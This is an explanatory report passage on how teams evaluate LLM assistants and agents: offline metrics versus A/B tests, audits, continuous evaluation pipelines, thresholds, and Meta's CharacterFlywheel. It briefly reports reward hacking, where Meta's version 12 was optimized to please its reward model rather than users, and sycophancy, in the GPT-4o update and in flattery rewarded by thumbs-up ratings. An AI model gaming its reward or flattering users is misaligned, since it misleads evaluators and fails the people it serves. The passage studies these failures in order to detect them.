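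Mixing small and large changes can create a correlation between offline gains and online effects that doesn't help a team choose between similar versions. In Schultzberg's example, the offline gain doesn't predict the online effect within either of two kinds of change, but one kind has higher average effects on both measures. Pooling the two kinds makes the offline gain appear to explain 81% of the variation in the online effect. Nubank's data don't establish whether a three-point offline gain would predict an online difference between two versions with the same tools.

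The table also shows that a team can't assume the relationship between offline failures and satisfaction measured on one agent will hold for another. Debt management gained 40 points of satisfaction with a 3.5-point fall in offline failures, while credit limits gained only 4.5 points with much larger falls. The agents had different grading criteria and starting points, so there is no reason to expect the ratios to match.

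Nubank's judges were only moderately accurate, matching the majority label of three analysts in 73% to 89% of test cases on four of the five criteria. If the correlation is real, an imperfect judge can still produce a score that tracks satisfaction, though even perfect accuracy would not guarantee this.

### GitHub Copilot and Meta's assistant

GitHub Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares five offline benchmarks with 20 completed A/B tests across two phases of development. None of the correlations it presents was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The most consistent benchmark estimates which suggestions users would accept or reject. Candidate models with a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections on this benchmark tended to have fewer dismissed suggestions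 online, with rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in the two phases.

Higher scores on another benchmark correlated with more dismissed suggestions (0.84 and 0.60), but only weakly with more accepted ones (0.25 and 0.05). That benchmark may mostly measure how often a model makes suggestions.

These results don't show that the benchmarks are useless. With ten experiments, even a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and noise in the A/B tests makes all the correlations look weaker. Users' experience also depends on more than the model. When the editor stopped showing suggestions that a user had already ignored, dismissals fell by 22%, although the model was unchanged.

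The largest comparison comes from Meta and involves a chat assistant that can use tools. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They applied it to each candidate model's replies in 4,832 fixed cases, then used a formula to combine its score with three other features, including whether the candidate belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the current model. They froze the formula and later checked its predictions against 113 comparisons from eight new experiments, each measuring engagement over seven days.

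| | Classifier alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise or fall | 72 | 75 |
| Confirmed by the A/B test | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite to the A/B test | 31 | 0 |
| A/B result unclear | 17 | 17 |

This is the best evidence so far that an offline measure can predict A/B results. But all 31 wrong predictions concerned models from different tiers, and most of the formula's advantage came from knowing the tier. For models in the same tier, its F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the classifier alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta's teams mostly choose between models in the same tier, such as two versions of a prompt. Li and colleagues made the predictions before the results were in, but chose this analysis afterwards.

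On a shared set of 157 comparisons, the full method had an F1 of 0.72. Of five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks, the best scored 0.47 and the worst made no correct predictions.

Continuing the test conversations with a simulated user seemed to help. Scoring 250 conversations over three more turns gave slightly better predictions than scoring single replies in 5,000. But Li and colleagues chose that setup using the same data, and a broader check didn't confirm that the extra turns improved the predictions.

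### Random audits

If the shop starts releasing changes on their offline scores alone, it stops collecting the A/B results that would show whether those scores still predict what helps customers. Under the rule above, it would run A/B tests only on changes scoring between about −3 and +3 points. If engineers learned to write prompts that raise the judge's score without helping customers, the harm would come from changes above +3, which the shop no longer tests, and results from the remaining tests could look the same as before.

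In Schultzberg's simulations, offline gains above two points began to reduce the online benefit partway through. The simulated team kept releasing about 19 changes per period without tests, and 31% of them were harmful instead of the promised 10% or less. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

The remedy is to A/B test some of the changes that the team would otherwise release untested. The team must select these changes at random rather than pick the ones it doubts. When the simulated team tested 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after 3.5 periods. Testing need not delay a release, since the team can give most users the new version and keep a small random group on the old one.

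Audits suit teams that release many changes. In the simulation, detection typically took about 27 audits (19 × 0.4 × 3.5). If the shop released ten changes a year without full tests and audited four of them, it would need more than six years to reach 27, so it would do better to A/B test every change.

### What short A/B tests miss

An A/B test measures only what happens while it runs. Meta's results cover seven days. GitHub counted how many accepted characters were still in the code after 30 seconds and after five minutes, which is too soon to find most bugs. If the shop's assistant gives a customer the wrong returns deadline, the customer may discover the mistake a month later. A test on 5% of customers also can't show what happens when customers tell each other that the assistant gives refunds easily.

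The outcome can also be a poor measure of what is good for users. Li and colleagues warn that people may return within six hours because the first answer didn't help. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test because users liked it.

Rare failures are hard to detect even in a large test. Suppose a candidate doubles the rate of a serious error from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, and each version handles 50,000. The shop would expect 5 errors with the old version and 10 with the new. The difference of 5 has a standard error of about 3.9, so the shop could easily mistake it for chance.

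Average outcomes can also hide faults that a person would notice immediately. Gong and colleagues added a check of 19 known problem cases because some candidates misplaced inserted code in ways that their A/B averages didn't reveal. Li and colleagues note that averages can also hide benefits when a change helps a small group of users.

Picking the winner of many A/B tests favors versions that scored well by chance, as does repeated tuning on one test set. GitHub tested 24 candidates and reported 12 measures for each experiment. With the final model and its editor changes, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions (p = 0.045), but Gong and colleagues note that this is not significant after correction for the 12 measures. A second test of the chosen version on new users would give a fairer estimate. Keeping a small random group on the old version for several months would reveal effects that take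 longer to appear.

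## How continuous evaluation pipelines are built

The shop will change its assistant many times a year, by switching models, rewording an instruction or adding a tool. Because designing a new evaluation for each change would take too long, teams build a continuous evaluation pipeline, a routine that turns production failures into test questions and tests every change on them before release.

| Stage | What passes to the next stage | Decision | Common failure |
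|---|---|---|---|
| Record runs | Full records | What to store | Records lack tool results, so nobody can reconstruct a fault |
| Remove personal data | Records that staff may read | What to delete or replace | Removal also deletes details that graders need |
| Sample | A few hundred runs and their selection chances | How many complaints and how many random runs to take | Staff read only complaints |
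| Grade | Pass or fail, with a reason | What counts as a failure | The LLM judge misses a whole type of failure |
| Group failures | A list of causes and their frequency | What to fix first | Staff group by symptom and can't find the cause |
| Add cases | A new version of the evaluation set | Which cases to keep | Near-copies of one failure fill the set |
| Test each change | Scores for the candidate and the current system | Reject or continue | The set is too small to separate a real difference from chance |
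| Run in shadow | Graded pairs of replies | Reject or continue | Recorded customers respond only to the current system |
| Release to a few users | Early results from customers | Expand, wait or reverse | Too few customers take part to reveal moderate harm |
| Monitor | New runs, complaints and alarms | Reverse or investigate | Staff ignore alarms that go off too often |

### From a production run to a test question

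*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy for each run, along with every tool call, permission check and human approval. If a shop changes its agent's prompt on Tuesday and complaints rise on Thursday, staff can use these records to check whether the complaints come from conversations that used the new prompt.

These records can leak personal data, so the shop should restrict access and remove names and addresses before most staff read them. If each order number is replaced with its own invented number, used throughout the conversation, a grader can still check whether the assistant looked up the right order.

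In its January 2026 guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic recommends grading with short programs where they work and LLM judges where they don't, with people checking the judges. It suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. It also advises grading the result instead of the steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's writer didn't expect. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the expected answer. This was graded as a failure, though an airline might consider that grade correct.

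Staff then group the failures by cause. A wrong delivery date might come from the model, the order lookup or an outdated help page, and each needs a different repair. *AgentLens* (2026) describes an evaluation system for coding agents that gives judges the full record of a conversation and the reason it ended, so they can trace a worse result to a fault in the surrounding software.

New test cases should cover both situations where a behavior is wanted and situations where it isn't. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chatbot, it included questions that need a search and others that don't, because testing only the first kind would have favored a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for each case to prove it can be solved. If a strong model fails a case in every one of many attempts, the case is usually broken.

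### A sensible change that did harm

Rewording a prompt is the easiest change a team can make, so teams are tempted to release a new version without a full test. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five prompt versions on two small open models, using three tasks with 30 cases each. One version added general rules to the end of the user's prompt. The table shows how many cases passed.

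| Task | Qwen 2.5, original | Qwen 2.5, with rules | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 4 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Answering from documents, with citations | 26 | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Following formatting and refusal instructions | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

Qwen's total fell slightly, from 50 passes to 48, so a team looking only at the overall score would have missed both a large gain and a large loss. The rules also affected the two models differently, which is a reason to retest old prompts after changing the model.

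The experiment was small. Commey wrote the tasks, prompts and checks, generated many of the cases from templates, and ran each case once per prompt. Differences of two or three cases could easily be due to chance. The fall from 26 to 9 shows that replies stopped meeting the task's requirements, but it doesn't prove that the answers became false, because the checks on cited answers looked for citation marks and expected words.

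Testing everything after each change can be slow. In ordinary software, engineers can often tell from the changed code which tests to repeat, but She and Lin point out that engineers can't tell from a change to an agent which questions it will affect. They estimate the full score from a partial run, though they haven't tested whether those estimates would lead to the same release decisions as a full run. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a replay system at the video-editing company Descript that is built from real user projects and measures quality, cost and speed in under six hours per model change.

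### Frozen and refreshed sets

A team needs a fixed set of questions to compare this year's assistant with last year's, and a second set that it updates with recent traffic. The fixed set gradually stops resembling what customers send. Scores on the updated set can change because of new questions as well as changes to the assistant. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), for example, the tested system's success rate fell as the question bank became harder.

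Suppose the shop updates its evaluation questions in July and tests a candidate system at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, the team runs the current system and the candidate on both the old and new versions of the set.

| | June questions | July questions |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 92% | 85% |
| Candidate | 93% | 88% |

The candidate scores one point higher than the current system on the June questions and three points higher on the July questions. The July questions are harder, lowering the current system's score by seven points and the candidate's by five. Comparing the current system's June score with the candidate's July score would therefore make the candidate look four points worse.

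The July column is the better guide for deciding whether to release, as long as the new questions were sampled randomly from traffic. If the team added only questions that the current system had failed, the comparison would favor the candidate, as with the red-team cases.

Model providers retire old versions, so the current system has to answer the July questions while it can still run. With one such overlap each month, the shop can link scores over a year, but the errors build up, which does not happen with the frozen set. If each link has an independent error of one point, twelve links have a combined error of about 3.5 points.

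The correct answer to a fixed test question can change over time. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests that look up the expected answer in the company's current systems each time they run. This works well for facts such as an order's status. When a shop changes its returns window, however, it should also drop the affected questions from long-term comparisons, because an older assistant's answers were correct at the time.

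Anthropic separates tests by purpose too. Capability tests start with a low pass rate and measure progress on hard tasks, while regression tests should pass nearly every time and show when something has broken. Once the assistant passes almost all of a capability set, its questions can become regression tests, and the team needs harder questions for measuring capability. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because it tested single-attempt coding tasks, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex work.

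The team also has to record the judge's version, including its model and prompt. When either changes, the team should regrade stored replies from both systems with the new judge.

### Setting thresholds

Requiring every regression test to pass would block almost every release. If the assistant passes each of 500 tests 99% of the time, it has only a 0.7% chance of passing them all in one run. A better rule is to compare the candidate with the current system and repeat any test that changes from pass to fail. The pipeline can still block a release for any serious failure, such as an unauthorized refund, but a candidate that passes 100 tests for such failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

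The size of the set limits how small a drop the team can detect. Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a difference of five percentage points. That range is about right for a fall from 92% to 87%, which takes roughly 590 cases, but a fall from 83% to 78% takes about 980. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed.

Commey recommends that the first release to customers cover 5–10% of traffic and be monitored for 24 to 48 hours. The shop handles 100,000 conversations a month, so 5% for 48 hours is about 333 conversations. If 10% of conversations normally end with a transfer to staff, about 33 of these would, and an alarm set at 50 transfers would go off by chance about once in 400 releases. The alarm would almost always detect a doubling of the transfer rate but would miss a rise to 15% nearly half the time.

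*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists other triggers for reversing a release, including signs of leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls. Commercial monitoring products are also starting to support live comparisons. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog's monitoring software can now compare versions of an agent on production traffic.

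Alarms that run continuously need stricter thresholds. If the shop checks 20 slices every day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about six false alarms a month. Drift alarms add to that number, and many of them concern changes that don't affect quality.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

In March 2026 Meta published *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed account of a loop between traffic, training and evaluation. The paper describes how Meta improved the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company started from Llama 3.1 and built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

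After each release, software filtered the new conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix so that, for example, no character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. Annotators then chose the more engaging of two replies. Their choices trained a reward model to score replies, and those scores were used to train and evaluate the next chat model. Candidate models also went through public benchmarks, human comparisons and a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

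Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both of Meta's engagement measures. Breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, rose by up to 8.8%. Depth, the amount of use per active person, rose by up to 19.4%. Depth alone would be a poor measure because it can rise when casual users leave.

The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model trained on user traffic had scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while the one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had been optimized to score well on the first reward model rather than to satisfy users. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. That limit comes mainly from one failure, so it isn't a reliable threshold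 for other teams.

Meta kept the evaluation conversations separate from the training conversations, but this didn't prevent the problem, because training had optimized the model for the same kind of reward model that later graded it. A team therefore needs human graders or a judge that wasn't used in training. Even before launch, reward models had rated new versions more favorably than people did, choosing each one in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, while people chose it in 50.2% to 52.5%.

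Keeping test data separate matters even if a team never trains a model, because engineers can overfit a prompt to the test, for example by copying test questions into the prompt as examples. The shop should split its data by customer so that parts of the same dispute don't end up in both sets.

The Meta team's results also show how quickly a judge can go out of date. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch but only 57.2% of those from October, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October labels to the training data raised agreement on the October comparisons to 72.1%. The batches may have differed in more than their dates, so changes in users' behavior may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a team that checked the judge only in September would not have known how poorly it performed in October.

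The labels used to check a judge also need checking. On comparisons labeled by a single annotator, one reward model scored 59.0% both before and after training. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, its score rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. The comparisons with agreement are probably easier, but the single labels were too noisy to show the improvement.

The loop's goal was engagement, which is different from benefit to the user. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so training on those ratings can repeat the GPT-4o problem. They stopped optimizing for the ratings directly but kept engagement as the target. They also report less rule-breaking by characters and fewer unnecessary refusals, but neither these measures nor the engagement figures show whether people benefited from chatting more. If the shop used conversation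 length as the target in the same loop, it would reward an assistant that takes longer to solve a problem.

### Why results often lead to no change

A team can run every stage of the pipeline and still not know what to fix. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, at organizations from tiny start-ups to large corporations. Seventeen of them struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements.

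Most relied on people's judgment. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with subject experts, and 12 began with informal "vibe checks", while only three actively used LLM judges. *Measuring Agents in Production* also found, in its larger survey, that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

Some results were too vague to act on. One tester found a training chatbot patronizing, but the team couldn't tell from this whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause, because the model, its settings and the document search all interact. Nobody replied when one interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if its answers scored badly on how well the documents supported them.

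van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams write down, for each component, its likeliest failure, how they would detect it and what they could change. They also suggest short weekly meetings to review the evidence, and changing one thing at a time. The advice is sensible, but it comes from practices that interviewees described and from earlier research, and the study did not test it. Most of the interviewees came through professional networks, and all of them described their own work, between February and May 2025. Practice may have improved since then.

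The study also argues that informal checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models and that teams should organize them better instead of replacing them. Interviews can't establish that informal checks find failures that formal tests miss, but this happened with the GPT-4o update.

Based on Anthropic's experience, it may help to have a dedicated team maintain the testing software while product staff and subject experts write most of the tests and run them. At the shop, support staff would write the tests, since they know which wrong answers upset customers.

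### One month at the shop

Suppose the shop runs this pipeline in June, with its usual 100,000 conversations and 2,000 complaints. Each week, staff label 125 complaints and 125 other conversations, spending four minutes on each.

On 3 June a customer complains that the assistant refused a return as too late. The order had arrived in two parcels, nine days apart, and the assistant had counted the 14-day return period from the first parcel, although the item came in the second. By the end of the week, staff have found three such complaints in their sample and none in the 125 other conversations.

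At the weekly meeting, the team traces the fault to the order lookup, which lists both delivery dates without matching them to items. An engineer writes a short program that compares the deadlines in the assistant's replies with the delivery records. Of the week's 23,000 conversations, 60 involved a returns deadline for a split order, and 48 of those gave the wrong date. The LLM judge had passed 20 of the 48, because each wrong deadline was based on a real delivery date.

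Staff write 40 test cases. In half, the customer returns an item from the first parcel, and in the other half, an item from the second, so an assistant that always uses the later date will fail half of them. The engineers work with 20 of the cases, ten of each kind, and don't see the rest. The current assistant passes ten of those 20.

The team first adds an instruction to check all dates carefully and explain the returns policy. This raises the result to 17 out of 20. But on the frozen set of 500 questions, 10 failures become passes and 25 passes become failures, a net loss of three percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2. The assistant has started reciting the returns policy to customers who only want to know where their parcel is, and the team rejects the change.

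The second attempt keeps the instructions unchanged and modifies the order lookup to return a delivery date for each item. The assistant now passes all 20 of the engineers' cases and 19 of the 20 they hadn't seen. On the frozen set, it newly passes five questions and newly fails four.

A three-day shadow run on a random 5% of conversations would include only one or two about split-order deadlines, so the team also copies every such conversation. The run then has 26 relevant cases and about 500 others. Staff read the 26, plus 34 in which the judge preferred the current assistant's reply, and find no new faults. The shop then gives the new version to 5% of customers for 48 hours. Staff receive 31 transfers from it, well below the alarm limit of 50, so the shop releases it to everyone.

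| Work in June | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Labelling 1,000 conversations | 67 |
| Labelling 100 of them a second time to measure agreement | 7 |
| Four half-hour meetings of four people | 8 |
| Writing 40 test cases | 10 |
| Reading the 44 frozen-set replies whose result changed | 3 |
| Reading 60 pairs from the shadow run | 4 |
| Total | 99 |

That is a little over half of one full-time job, not counting the engineers' work on the repair.

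The monthly failure rate would not have revealed the fault or its repair. The shop estimates that rate at about 1.6% with a standard error of 0.44 points, so two months must differ by about 1.2 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. The wrong deadlines affected only 0.2% of conversations. The program that checks deadlines is much more sensitive. In the week after the release, it found two errors instead of 48, both in orders that included an exchanged item.

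Staff put those two on the list for July. The 20 cases that the engineers never saw become part of the regression tests, and every later version of the assistant has to answer them before release.
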